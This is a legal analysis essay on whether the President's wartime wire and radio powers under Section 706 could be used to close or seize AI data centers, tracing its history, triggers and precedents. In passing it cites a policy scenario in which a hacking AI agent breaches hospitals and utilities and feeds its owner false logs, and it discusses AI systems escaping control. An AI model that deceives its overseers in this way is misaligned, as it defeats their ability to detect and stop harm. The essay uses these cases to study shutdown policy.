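# Does Section 706 of the Communications Act Reach AI Data Centers?

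## What Section 706 says and why it is raised for AI

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the US President war powers over communications. The President can give essential messages priority on carriers' networks, close radio stations and, after proclaiming a state or threat of war, close or take over facilities for wire communication. Congress wrote these powers for the telegraph, the telephone and the radio. It is an open question whether they also reach AI data centers, and whether a President could use them to stop an AI training run or shut down a model already in public use.

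No court appears to have decided whether Section 706 reaches AI data centers, and no published analysis appears to apply the section's wire provisions to one. An answer has to come from the statute's text and from how courts have interpreted similar laws.

### What a shutdown order would have to reach

A data center is a building or campus full of servers, with the power supply, cooling and network cables they need. Many operators rent out their servers' computing power over the internet as a cloud service, and customers may not know which building their work runs in. The largest AI models need an AI cluster, which is thousands of specialized chips, in one or more data centers, connected by fast cabling so that they work as one computer. Training is the computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, such as questions put to a chatbot.

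Large training runs are much easier to find than deployed models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. Measured by performance, most AI chips now sit in relatively few large data centers, so a large training run can be traced to a site, while a deployed model may run at many. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, argue from the government's perspective that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as fairly straightforward while a system stays inside data centers, and much harder once it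 has spread to personal computers.

An AI agent is a model that a program lets act on other systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies at least six places where someone could halt one: the model itself, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips underneath, and the electricity supply. Different firms usually control these places.

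### Why a 1934 statute comes up at all

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from several countries and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop anything. The only American one of the seven, California's AI Transparency Act, requires a provider to revoke a customer's license if the customer has disabled the labeling of AI-generated content. He found no AI-specific federal power to halt a running system, though a July 2026 bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create one. He also found no instrument in force in any of the countries he covered that reaches the servers, the chips or the power supply.

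His survey covers only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, so it excludes a wartime communications law like Section 706. Such a law might matter in the gap he describes, because Section 706 applies to facilities and the equipment inside them. If it covers data centers, it covers the physical layer that the AI-specific rules do not address.

Officials have already stretched other laws in this way. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. General access returned on July 1. Perez notes that the government framed the order as an export control but never published it or stated its legal basis. The Biden administration had earlier used the Defense Production Act, a Korean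 War statute for securing military supplies, to make AI companies report on their training runs. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, the core of that act was meant for steel mills and tank factories and "maps awkwardly" onto a dispute about AI safety guardrails.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) ranks possible government responses to an AI system that has escaped human control. Shutting down networks and denying the system computing infrastructure come in the middle of his scale, below cutting off power and production. He adds that such steps need authorization at the level of national security. Colgan and colleagues doubt that US law gives the government adequate authority to force network operators to disconnect a facility, calling the existing legal powers "ill-suited, untested, or both".

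*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that no federal agency can now restrict frontier AI at its source, for instance by controlling access to models or the publication of their weights, and that only an explicit grant from Congress would change this. The argument does not settle whether Section 706 reaches AI, because it concerns agencies and the section gives its powers to the President by name. But the government would face a similar objection, since the section mentions neither computers nor software.

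Most recent attention to emergency communications powers has had little to do with AI. Raw Story's *Trump sitting on emergency powers to 'take over the internet'* (2026) reports a warning by the writer David Frum, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush, about what President Trump could do to the internet. Matthew Conaty, a former official of the Federal Communications Commission, comes closer to the subject of AI in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*. Concerned about free speech, he suggests that a President could use the section's priority provision to slow the data centers behind disfavored online platforms by acting on their network traffic. Such an order might slow a chatbot for its users, but it would barely affect a training run, because most of its data moves between chips inside the cluster.

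### The Act, the Commission and a confusing number

The Communications Act is the central federal law on communications, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) administers it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025), the Act gives the FCC broad authority over telecommunications services such as landline telephony, radio transmissions (including broadcasting and mobile phones), and cable television. Under the Act, a carrier is a company that transmits other people's communications for hire, and the FCC regulates how it does so.

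Congress enacted the war powers as section 606, in title VI of the Act. In October 1984 it passed a cable television law that put the new cable rules in title VI and moved the older provisions to title VII, so section 606 became section 706. The U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, is numbered separately and kept the section at 47 U.S.C. § 606. "Section 606" in a wartime document and "Section 706" in a recent article therefore refer to the same provision.

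A different Section 706, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, causes more confusion. It concerns the spread of broadband and figured in the long dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. TechFreedom (2023), a policy group, told the FCC that the section grants no regulatory authority and that its subsection (b) only requires reports. EPIC (2024), a privacy organization, relied on the section in a court brief about equal access to broadband. Neither group's argument bears on war powers.

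### The eight subsections

Subsection (a) allows the President, while the United States is engaged in a war, to direct carriers to give priority to communications he judges essential to national defense and security. He can issue the orders directly, through people he designates, or through the FCC. A carrier that complies is immune from civil and criminal liability for giving that priority.

Subsection (b) makes it a crime in wartime to obstruct interstate or foreign communication by physical force or threats of force, and it authorizes the President to use the armed forces to prevent such obstruction.

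Subsection (c), the radio power, has by far the loosest trigger. It applies in a war, a threat of war, or a "state of public peril or disaster or other ...", or when the aim is to keep the country neutral. The President may then suspend FCC rules for any device that emits electromagnetic radiation, close radio stations, remove their equipment or hand the stations to a government department. Servers emit some radiation, but apart from radio stations, the closing power covers only devices that could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. That limit dates from a 1951 amendment about equipment an enemy might use to navigate. As written, subsection (c) might let a President close a data center's satellite link, but it offers no evident way to close the computers.

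Congress added subsection (d), which covers wire communication, in January 1942, weeks after the United States entered the Second World War. Once the President has proclaimed a state or threat of war, he may suspend or amend the FCC's rules for wire facilities if he deems it necessary for national security and defense. On the same conditions, he may "cause the closing of any facility or station for wire communication" and have its "apparatus and equipment" removed, or authorize any government department to use or control the facility. For AI, the relevant powers are those to close and take over facilities, because they apply to buildings and machines. The authority lapses six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if both houses of Congress pass a resolution to end it.

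The remaining subsections cover compensation, limits on the powers, and penalties. Under subsection (e), the President sets the payment for government use or control, and an owner who thinks it too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. Subsection (f) leaves state taxes and ordinary state police regulations largely in place. Subsection (g) bars the President from changing FCC rules in any way that the FCC could not, and ends every measure taken under the wire power when that power expires. Subsection (h) makes willful disobedience a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine for an individual and a fine of up to $5,000 for a company. For anyone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, the maximum rises to 20 years and $20,000.

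| Power | Trigger | Target | What the President may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority power, 706(a) | A war in which the United States is engaged | Carriers subject to the Act | Order them to give chosen communications preference |
| Radio power, 706(c) | Proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency; or the preservation of neutrality | Radio stations, and emitting devices usable for navigation beyond five miles | Suspend or amend FCC rules; close the station or device and remove equipment; authorize government use or control |
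| Wire power, 706(d) | Proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States | Facilities and stations for wire communication | Suspend or amend FCC rules; close the facility and remove equipment; authorize government use or control |

Popular accounts tend to conflate these triggers. The telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce, in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed*, writes as though any purported national emergency would make all of the section's powers available. Reissman's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications*, which summarizes Conaty's research, ties the priority power to a "national emergency", though that power requires a war. Joyce also states that no President has ever invoked the section, but the notes in the U.S. Code list an executive order of December 10, 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor, on the control of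 radio stations and the priority of communications.

Section 706 is still in force, and the executive branch plans for its use. Executive Order 13618 delegates the priority, radio and wire powers to the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, provided the President first issues any proclamation and makes any findings the statute requires. Congress last changed the substance of the text in 1951, long before the internet existed.

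### The two conditions

For an order against an AI data center, everything turns on two conditions in subsection (d), and the government would have to meet both.

The first is a proclamation that "there exists a state or threat of war involving the United States". Other kinds of emergency are not enough. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it on rented capacity in a data center. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds its owner false logs so that nobody notices. A President could plausibly call that a national emergency, which would be enough under the radio power. The wire power would require him to proclaim a war or the threat of one, even though no foreign state appears to be involved. A President who wanted to halt a training run before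 any harm had occurred might find the proclamation even harder to justify, unless he could tie the run to a conflict with another country.

The second condition is that the target be a "facility or station for wire communication". A telephone exchange plainly qualifies, but it is much less obvious that a data center training an AI model does, even though cables run through it and its customers reach it by wire. The government would probably start from the Act's definition. The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable, and includes the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission". An AI company would reply that in a data center the transmission is incidental to the computing.

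## What Congress meant the wire power to cover

Congress based the wire power on the radio power already in the 1934 Act and on a 1918 resolution that let President Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph companies. This history gives the government a fairly good argument that the wire power reaches private networks as well as carriers. The argument that it reaches computers is much weaker, because the committee that recommended the power wrote only about lines that carry messages.

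### The 1918 takeover

After the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, Wilson signed *Executive Order No. 2604, April 28, 1917* (1917), which barred telegraph, telephone and cable companies from carrying messages into or out of the country, with some exceptions. He cited only the Constitution and the declaration of war as authority, but he had a specific grant from Congress for the larger step of taking over the companies.

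An appendix to the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (House Report 1546, 1941) reprints the joint resolution of July 16, 1918, which let the President take control of "any telegraph, telephone, marine cable, or radio system" for the rest of the war and operate it as needed. Six days later Wilson announced that he was taking every telegraph and telephone system in the country, along with its equipment and supplies. He put the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, in charge from the end of July. The existing managers and employees kept running the companies under their own names, and shareholders could still receive their regular dividends unless Burleson decided otherwise. A second proclamation took over American-owned marine cables on November 2, nine days before the armistice.

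Congress listed the businesses covered by the 1918 resolution by technology, so there was little doubt about which ones it included, although the takeover soon led to court cases. An AI data center would not fit that list. In 1942 Congress instead used a general term, "facility or station for wire communication", which helps the government because such a term can cover equipment that its drafters never saw. The 1918 resolution also had a different purpose. It let the government run the networks and keep them working, and it did not mention closing them.

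### Radio before wire

The power to close facilities came from radio law. In the law review article *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, Opderbeck traces section 606 to the Radio Act of 1912, which Wilson used to put the country's radio stations under the Navy. In 1934 Congress let the President close "any station for radio communication" and remove its equipment, but gave him no matching power over wire.

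Congress probably left wire out of the closure power deliberately, since the priority power and the wartime ban on obstructing communication in the same section did cover it. The 1918 authority had lapsed by 1941, so no statute let a President close a telephone exchange, even in a war, though he could close a radio station in a national emergency.

To fill this gap, officials backed a new law, although they could have argued that the radio power already reached wire lines connected to radio stations. Radio circuits often connected with wire circuits, and the Act's definition of radio communication, like its definition of wire communication, covers "incidental" facilities and services. An AI company could cite this history to argue that if a telephone line connected to a radio station needed its own statute, a computer connected to a telephone line probably does too. The comparison is inexact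 because officials in 1941 wanted power over all wire networks, including those with no link to radio.

### House Report 1546

The committee recommended the wire power on December 18, 1941, eleven days after Pearl Harbor. It relied heavily on the Defense Communications Board, a group of FCC, military, State Department and Treasury officials who planned for wartime communications.

The committee's main concern was speed. The Army or Navy might need to close, use or control a line immediately, and without a new law the government would first have to negotiate a contract with the owner. Several thousand independent telephone companies controlled their own facilities, and there were also telegraph and cable operators. The committee did not doubt that the large companies would cooperate, but it thought the government could not rely on agreements with so many owners when wartime needs were so hard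 to predict. It also wanted wire and radio under the same authority, because each could often substitute for the other.

In a part of this argument that matters for AI, the committee pointed out that thousands of miles of wire facilities belonged to "non-common-carrier companies which are engaged in other businesses". It gave no examples, but electric utilities, for one, ran private telephone lines between their plants.

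This is probably the most useful passage in the committee report for the government, because the committee gave the existence of companies that do not sell communications as a reason for the bill. AI companies are generally not carriers, and their lawyers would probably argue that a communications statute does not apply to them. The statute's wording also supports the government, since the priority power applies to a "carrier subject to" the Act, while the wire power applies to "any facility or station". Many judges now give committee reports little weight, so this difference in wording would probably matter more than the passage. Together they make a good case that the wire power reaches the private fiber a cloud company lays between its data centers, even though the company's main business is computing.

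But the remark does not extend to that main business. The committee measured the facilities in miles, which suggests that it was thinking of lines, and it specified that "wire" included cables. If the government had closed an electric utility's wire facilities in 1942, it would have shut down the telephone lines but not the generators. On the same reading, a President could order the closure of the fiber that serves a data center, but the chips inside would belong to the "other business". To reach the chips, the government would have to show that they are themselves part of a communication facility, and the report does not support that claim.

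The committee also tried to reassure the industry. It did not endorse government control or ownership of communications, and it wrote that no agency planned "to take over and operate communication systems in general". The President was to use the power "in particular instances". Congress did not write these assurances into the statute, which covers "any" facility, but they would help a company fighting a sweeping order. Closing one AI cluster would fit the committee's account better than closing every large data center in the country. Even that narrower order would differ from what the committee had in mind if the government issued it to stop a computation, because the committee wanted control over the means of communication.

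The original bill applied the deadline of six months after the war only to the suspension of FCC rules. Before recommending the bill, the committee moved the deadline so that it also limited closings and government control. The law that Congress enacted on January 26, 1942 added a restriction, subsection (g), that was not in the committee's draft. These changes limited how long the power lasts and what the President can do to FCC rules, but they did not change what the power covered, which was "any facility or station for wire communication".

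### How the government used the power

Less than six weeks later, Roosevelt (1942) gave the wire power to the Defense Communications Board in *Executive Order 9089*. The Board could select particular facilities, or whole classes of them, for the military or another agency to close, control or inspect. Roosevelt told the Board to act only where the war effort required it and to disrupt industry as little as possible. As in 1918, owners would keep operating as usual unless the government decided otherwise.

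Roosevelt also specified that the order's terms had the meanings defined in section 3 of the Act. The first President to use the wire power therefore tied its reach to the statutory definition of wire communication. That makes it harder for a later President to argue that the phrase has a looser meaning in wartime.

The clearest use of the power came within two months. According to the FCC's *Eleventh Annual Report* (1946), the Board ordered the closure of the French Telegraph Cable Company's facilities in the continental United States on May 1, 1942. The order almost certainly rested on the wire power, because neither the priority power nor the radio power allows the government to close a cable company.

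Henry Haye (1942), the Vichy French ambassador in Washington, described the result in a cable to his government that Canadian codebreakers intercepted, now archived in *Reel 17428*. The company's director had told Haye that he was forced to shut the company's offices on May 6 and could no longer send or receive telegrams. The closure made little practical difference because the company had been out of service since February 12, when its last cable, from New York to the Azores, broke near the American coast in unexplained circumstances. The Board canceled the order in January 1945.

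The United States was not at war with France, although *War in Sight* (Wairarapa Times-Age, 1942), a New Zealand press report on the closure, quoted a New York newspaper's view that such a war might be imminent. The Board apparently did not think the wire power was limited to property linked to a declared enemy. The statute supports that view, since it requires a war or threat of war but no connection between the enemy and the facility.

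The Board also cited the wire power for milder measures. NAB (1942), the broadcasters' trade association, printed the Board's Order 20, which gave urgent war-related long-distance calls priority from November 1, 1942. For the most urgent calls, telephone companies could interrupt other people's conversations. The Board also relied on the priority power, so the order does not prove that the wire power alone would have been enough. Other orders banned congratulatory telegrams and restricted telegraph companies' side services, such as shopping for customers, but the FCC did not record which power the Board used for those.

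Every company or industry that the FCC names as a target of the Board's orders was in the telegraph, telephone, cable or radio business. The FCC's account covers only the year to June 1945 in detail, so the Board may have issued an earlier order against a company in another line of work. But no known order extended beyond a company's communications equipment to its other machinery.

The National Archives' *Records of the Board of War Communications* (the Board's name from June 1942) confirms that the Board ordered stations and facilities to close during the war. It canceled many of its orders in August 1945, as the war ended. Truman (1947) abolished the Board and revoked Roosevelt's delegation in *Executive Order 9831*. Congress then set July 25, 1947 as the end of the war for purposes of Section 706, so the wartime authority expired by late January 1948. No President appears to have used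 the wire power since.

### Later changes and outdated wording

In 1951, Congress amended the section to add the criminal penalties in subsection (h), which apply to wire orders as well as radio orders. It also extended the radio power to certain "devices" that emit signals, but it did not change the description of wire facilities. An AI company could argue that when Congress wanted the section to reach equipment beyond communication stations, it named that equipment. The argument has some force, but the 1951 amendment dealt with a specific navigation problem, and Congress had no reason at the time to consider computers on a wire network.

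Presidents have continued to delegate the section's powers. The notes in the U.S. Code list a 1951 order delegating authority to the FCC and a later one concerning the Office of Telecommunications Policy. A 1984 order, summarized in the IT Law Wiki's *Executive Order 12472*, divided wartime and emergency communications functions among the National Security Council, the White House science office and other agencies. President Obama replaced that arrangement in 2012 with Executive Order 13618, published in the Federal Register as *Assignment of National Security and Emergency Preparedness Communications Functions* (2012).

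A December 2020 order, *Governance and Integration of Federal Mission Resilience*, rewrote the relevant section of Obama's order but kept the delegation to the director of the science office and extended it to any future law that is substantially the same. The September 2024 printing of the U.S. Code still lists the delegation, though a President could have changed it since. These orders show that the executive branch regards the wire power as usable, but they cannot broaden it, because a President can delegate only the authority that Congress gave him.

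The section's wording is dated. Subsection (c) gives frequencies in kilocycles and megacycles, units that engineers replaced with hertz decades ago. It also lets the President act in the Canal Zone, a strip of Panama that ceased to be a US territory in 1979. Subsections (c) and (d) refer to "stations" from which the government can remove the "apparatus and equipment", which fits a telegraph office or a radio transmitter better than a network spread across many buildings. Congress did not change the war powers when it rewrote much of the Act in 1996, and it has never amended them to mention computers or packet networks such as the internet, which split data into small pieces and send each separately.

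A statute with old wording can cover new technology. Fiber-optic cable did not exist in 1942, but it carries messages along a line, as telegraph cable did, and few people would doubt that it is a facility for wire communication. Opderbeck reports that a Senate committee in 2010 understood the section to let a President shut down a modern network. An AI cluster is a harder case because it is used mainly for computing. Congress enacted the wire power before general-purpose electronic computers existed, so it had no occasion to decide whether to include them.

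## When a President may proclaim a state or threat of war

The President cannot use the wire power until he has proclaimed a state or threat of war. Fighting with another country would probably justify a proclamation, even if Congress had not declared war, and so would a serious danger of fighting. The escape of an American company's AI model, with no foreign state involved, would be a weak basis for one, because Congress left ordinary national emergencies out of the wire power. Courts would probably decide for themselves what "threat of war" means, but they would defer to the President on most of the facts.

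### The wording of the trigger

Before closing or taking over a facility under subsection (d), the President must proclaim that a "state or threat of war involving the United States" exists and deem the action necessary for national security and defense. A proclamation is a public act, so a private finding or a classified memo would not be enough. The President decides for himself whether the action is necessary, and he does not have to publish his reasons.

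The Act does not define "war", as Conaty notes in his article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. He was discussing the priority power, but the point applies equally to the wire power. He found little help in the case law or the legislative history. The FCC's rules are circular because they define a "wartime emergency" as a crisis that permits the President to use his Section 706 war powers. In a 2025 interview with the Boston broadcaster GBH, Conaty concluded that the drafters had left the President to decide when the country is at war.

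The lack of a definition does not require that conclusion. Courts normally give an undefined word the ordinary meaning it had when Congress enacted the law, and in January 1942 "war" meant armed conflict between nations or between organized sides within a nation. A war did not require a formal declaration. In the Prize Cases, during the Civil War, the Supreme Court accepted that the rebellion was a war although Congress had never declared one.

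The words "threat of war" allow the President to use the power before any fighting begins. The threat must still be one of war, so even a grave risk of sabotage or of a deadly accident would not qualify unless it could lead to armed conflict. It is less clear how close the war must be, because Congress did not write "imminent". The provision assumes the threat will end, which makes more sense if there must be a real prospect of war with an identifiable opponent. On a broader reading, any tension that made war more likely would be enough, but the power would then have been available throughout the Cold War, and its expiry six months after the threat ends would have meant very little.

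The phrase "involving the United States" excludes other countries' wars unless they threaten to draw the United States in. The radio power does not contain this phrase, and the President can use it to keep the United States neutral in other countries' wars.

The priority power requires no proclamation, but it applies only during a war in which the country "is engaged". In a crisis that had not yet led to fighting, the President could therefore close a telephone exchange but could not use subsection (a) to put military calls first. He might get the same result by having the Army take control of the exchange.

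### Why "national emergency" is missing

When Congress wrote the wire power, members could see that its wording was narrower than the radio power's. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce printed the radio power in its report just above the proposed wire provision, and only the radio power could be triggered by a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency."

The choice mattered at the time because Roosevelt had proclaimed national emergencies in September 1939 and May 1941, according to a note in the U.S. Code. If Congress had copied the radio trigger, those proclamations might have been enough to support an order against a telephone company. When Congress ended the wartime authority in 1947, it again distinguished war from national emergency. It set one end date for the declared wars and the two emergencies but named each separately.

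Courts usually presume that Congress intends different meanings when it uses different words in neighboring provisions. The presumption is fairly strong here because Congress added the wire power to the same section. So a President cannot meet the condition simply by proclaiming an emergency, or by treating "threat of war" as a synonym for a risk to national security.

The government could reply that the committee described the new power as "in substance the same" as the radio power and wanted both under one authority. But the committee also described the bill throughout as a measure for war or threatened war. It did not explain why it chose the narrower trigger. One possible reason is that radio stations used public airwaves under federal licenses, while telephone lines were private property that people relied on in daily life.

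A crisis can be both an emergency and a threat of war, and a President could issue a proclamation that covered both. The proclamation would support an order under the wire power only to the extent that it described a war or the threat of one.

### Which crises would qualify

A declared war is the easiest case, but Congress last declared one in June 1942, so requiring a declaration would have made the power almost useless since then. Subsection (d) also covers threats of war, which normally come before any declaration, and this shows that Congress did not intend to require one. Even in a declared war, the President would have to issue his own proclamation, because the subsection refers only to a proclamation by the President.

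The 2026 war with Iran is a better test of how the power would work today. On March 2, the White House (2026) told Congress that the United States had taken military action against Iran two days earlier and that Iranian missiles were attacking American forces. A ceasefire began on April 7. *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the President notified Congress on May 1 that the hostilities were over. This affected the 60-day limit that the 1973 War Powers Resolution places on military action without Congress's approval. The fighting later resumed. *Trump notifies Congress of new war against Iran* (O'Brien, Shane and Satter, 2026) reports that a letter dated July 10 notified lawmakers of new strikes and started another 60-day period.

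An exchange of fire on that scale between two states is a war in the ordinary sense, so a proclamation during the fighting would probably have been valid. A proclamation after the ceasefire might also have been valid. In his May 1 letter, Trump (2026) wrote that the hostilities had terminated but that the threat from Iran "remains significant", and he could have cited the same facts to proclaim a threat of war. The priority power would have been much more doubtful after the ceasefire, since it requires an ongoing war.

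No proclamation invoking Section 706 appears to have accompanied the war. The letters to Congress could hardly substitute for one, because they reported military action under a different law and proclaimed nothing. Presidents also have a reason not to proclaim a state of war. Administrations of both parties have argued that limited military operations are not "war" in the constitutional sense and so do not need Congress's approval, and such a proclamation would undercut that argument. A President could avoid this problem and still obtain the wire power by proclaiming only a threat of war.

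The Iran war also shows that the trigger protects AI companies much less when the country is already fighting someone, because a President might use that conflict to get around the trigger's limits. The closure of the French cable company in 1942 suggests that the facility need not be connected with the enemy. A President worried about an American AI model could proclaim a state of war with Iran, which would be true, and then deem it necessary for national security to close the cluster running the model. A company could call this a pretext, but old Supreme Court authority weighs against examining a President's motives.

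A cyberattack by a foreign state is harder to classify. Conaty observes that cyberwarfare makes "war" more difficult to define because it blurs the line between offense and defense. Suppose a foreign military ran AI agents on rented servers in the United States and used them to disable part of the American power grid. If the damage resembled that of a bombing, the President could plausibly proclaim a state of war. A smaller attack might still support proclaiming a threat of war, since retaliation by either side could lead to armed conflict. Spying and theft are weaker grounds because states routinely commit both without going to war.

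The government would also have to say who was behind the attack. Agents running on rented servers can hide where their instructions come from, and much of the evidence would be secret. Judges would probably accept the President's word that a foreign state was responsible. They might be less willing to defer to him if he blamed a criminal group and said only that a foreign government tolerated it.

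A race with a rival state to build more powerful AI would not by itself justify proclaiming a threat of war, since countries can compete for decades, even in weapons, without going to war. The case would be much stronger if the rival threatened force, for instance by warning that it would strike American data centers unless a particular training run stopped. That warning would be a threat of war on any reading, and the President could argue that closing the cluster used for the run would help avert war. In most versions of a race, though, he would be more likely to want to take control of the cluster for the military than to shut it down.

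The war requirement fits worst when a domestic company's model escapes control and no foreign state is involved. The hacking agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario could cause a disaster, but the United States would have nobody to be at war with. "Public peril", "disaster" and "national emergency" all describe the situation well, but Congress used those terms only for radio and left them out for wire.

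Government lawyers could answer that American law has recognized wars against opponents other than foreign states, including the Confederacy and al-Qaeda. But both were organized groups of people who had taken up arms, and Congress had authorized the use of force against al-Qaeda. A court that treated a runaway program as the enemy would have to give "war" a meaning that the Congress of 1942 would not have recognized. That reading would also support a major new power over the economy, and judges now expect Congress to grant such powers clearly.

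Some domestic accidents could still create a real threat of war. If an escaped American model broke into another nuclear power's military network, that country might blame the US government and prepare to retaliate. The President could then proclaim a threat of war even though neither government had intended a conflict. But the proclamation would rest on the danger of conflict with the other country, and a model that harmed only Americans would not create that danger.

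### What the courts did in 1919 and 1959

No court has reviewed a proclamation under the wire power, so it is uncertain whether a company could challenge one in court. The closest early precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. South Dakota* (1919), which arose from Wilson's takeover of the telephone system. The Postmaster General had set telephone rates nationwide, including rates for calls within a single state. South Dakota said the new rates were higher than its regulators allowed, and in January 1919 it sued the telephone companies to block them. The state won in its highest court, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed.

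The state argued in part that conditions in July 1918 had not justified a takeover and that the government had acted from improper motives. Chief Justice Edward White replied that this alleged "a mere excess or abuse of discretion", which judges could not review. He distinguished it from a "want of power", meaning that the President had no authority to act at all.

The state also argued that Congress had allowed only limited control of the telephone lines. White examined the 1918 resolution and concluded that it let the government take over the whole business, including the rates. The Court thus refused to consider whether the takeover was necessary, but it did decide what Congress had authorized.

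Congress had already declared war on Germany when *Dakota Central* arose, and the dispute was not about whether a war existed. Conaty therefore goes too far in interpreting the case as giving the President vast authority to define "war". The Court deferred to Wilson on whether the takeover was necessary, which the resolution left to him with the words "shall deem". Subsection (d) uses the same verb for the same kind of decision. An AI company would therefore have little chance of persuading a court that closing its cluster was unnecessary, but *Dakota Central* does not prevent it from arguing that there was no threat of war.

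The second case from 1919 is a weaker precedent because the trial court's decision was later set aside. Two cable companies sued the Postmaster General, claiming that the seizure of their lines in November 1918 had been unnecessary. The trial court in New York dismissed the suits, partly on the ground that the need for the seizure was not a question for judges. Conaty quotes its opinion as evidence of judicial deference. While the appeal was pending, however, the government returned the cables and the revenue it had collected. White (1919), in *Commercial Cable Company v. Burleson*, declared the dispute moot because nothing was left to decide, and ordered the lower court to set its decisions aside.

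The companies had objected that the government might seize the cables again, but White did not think that possibility was enough reason to continue the case. An AI company could face the same problem if the President halted a training run for two months and withdrew the order before an appeals court ruled. Courts today are more reluctant to dismiss a case because the defendant has stopped the disputed conduct, but the delay could still do the company more harm than a win could undo.

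Conaty also cites a later radio case as one of the few decisions to address the priority power directly. In 1958 the FCC reserved certain radio frequencies for the government at the request of a White House defense office. The FCC gave no advance notice, and the office's reasons were secret. Bendix, an aviation company, wanted one of the frequencies to test a device for preventing collisions between aircraft. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FCC's action in *Bendix Aviation Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (Danaher, 1959).

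*Bendix* rests mainly on section 305 of the Act, which lets the President assign frequencies to government stations, and on an executive order about telecommunications planning. It does not interpret the priority power, and it mentions the war powers only in a footnote, as a comparison. The decision is more useful as evidence of how a court might treat the President's account of a crisis. Danaher accepted that the national emergency Truman proclaimed in 1950, during the Korean War, remained a present concern, although the fighting had stopped six years earlier. He also declined to examine the classified material. A President who closed an AI cluster on secret evidence would cite both points, but the wire power requires more than a national emergency.

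### The Alien Enemies Act cases

More recent evidence comes from lawsuits over the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the President detain and remove citizens of an enemy country. The Act applies in a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" and the President publicly proclaims it. On March 14, 2025, President Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States, partly at the direction of Venezuela's government. The lawsuits that followed raised the question of whether judges can reject a President's claim that a condition for using a war power exists. A disputed "threat of war" would raise much the same question.

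The Supreme Court issued two rulings in the spring of 2025 but did not decide whether there was an invasion. In the first, it required detainees to bring their challenges in the districts where they were held, and required the government to give them notice and enough time to reach a court. The law professor Stephen Vladeck points out in a 2026 review of the litigation that Justice Kavanaugh described all nine justices as agreeing that judicial review was available. In the second, the Court blocked removals of detainees held in northern Texas and told the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, to consider whether the Act authorized the removals.

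In September 2025, a Fifth Circuit panel ruled against the President by two votes to one. Kudrin and Thomas (2025), in *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*, explain that the panel found the Alien Enemies Act's conditions unmet even on the government's own account of the facts. The majority interpreted the word "invasion" and concluded that what the President described did not amount to one, so it did not have to decide whether he was right about the gang. According to WBHM's *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan gang members*, the judges wrote that encouraging illegal migration was not the modern equivalent of sending "an armed, organized force". Judge Andrew Oldham, dissenting, said that the ruling went against more than 200 years of precedent.

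That reasoning would help an AI company, because a court could accept everything the President said about an escaped model, including its capabilities and the harm it had done, and still hold that it did not amount to a threat of war.

The panel's ruling is no longer in force because the full Fifth Circuit agreed on September 30, 2025, to rehear the case (*W.M.M. v. Trump*, 2025). Judge Leslie Southwick, who had written the panel's opinion, dissented. The government then used ordinary immigration law to remove the three detainees who had brought the case. On August 13, 2026, the court dismissed the appeal as moot in an opinion by Chief Judge Elrod that 14 of the other 16 judges joined (*W.M.M. v. Trump*, 2026). The government's own action thus left the main question unanswered, as it had in the cable case a century earlier.

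Vladeck thinks the government avoided a Supreme Court decision because it expected to lose. He reports that, by every public indication, nobody has been removed under the Act since March 15, 2025. But he notes that no binding precedent now prevents this President or a later one from relying on the same theory.

Judge James Ho, in a concurrence to Elrod's opinion, gave the fullest argument for deference. He would have upheld the proclamation, reasoning that the President, as commander in chief, must be able to identify an invasion in order to resist it. Courts do not question a declaration of war by Congress, he argued, so they should not question a proclamation of invasion by the President, especially when the Act covers even threatened attacks. He relied on *Martin v. Mott* (1827), in which the Supreme Court treated a President's decision that an invasion was an imminent danger as conclusive.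 The Court reasoned that the evidence might be secret or fall short of strict proof. Both considerations would apply to a threat of war involving AI.

The wording of subsection (d) also helps the government. The Alien Enemies Act requires both an invasion or similar event and a presidential proclamation of it. The wire power becomes available "upon proclamation" that a state or threat of war exists, so the government could argue that the proclamation is the only condition. The company's best answer is that the power expires six months after the "termination of such state or threat of war". Congress measured the time from the end of the threat rather than the end of the proclamation, which suggests that it expected the threat to be real.

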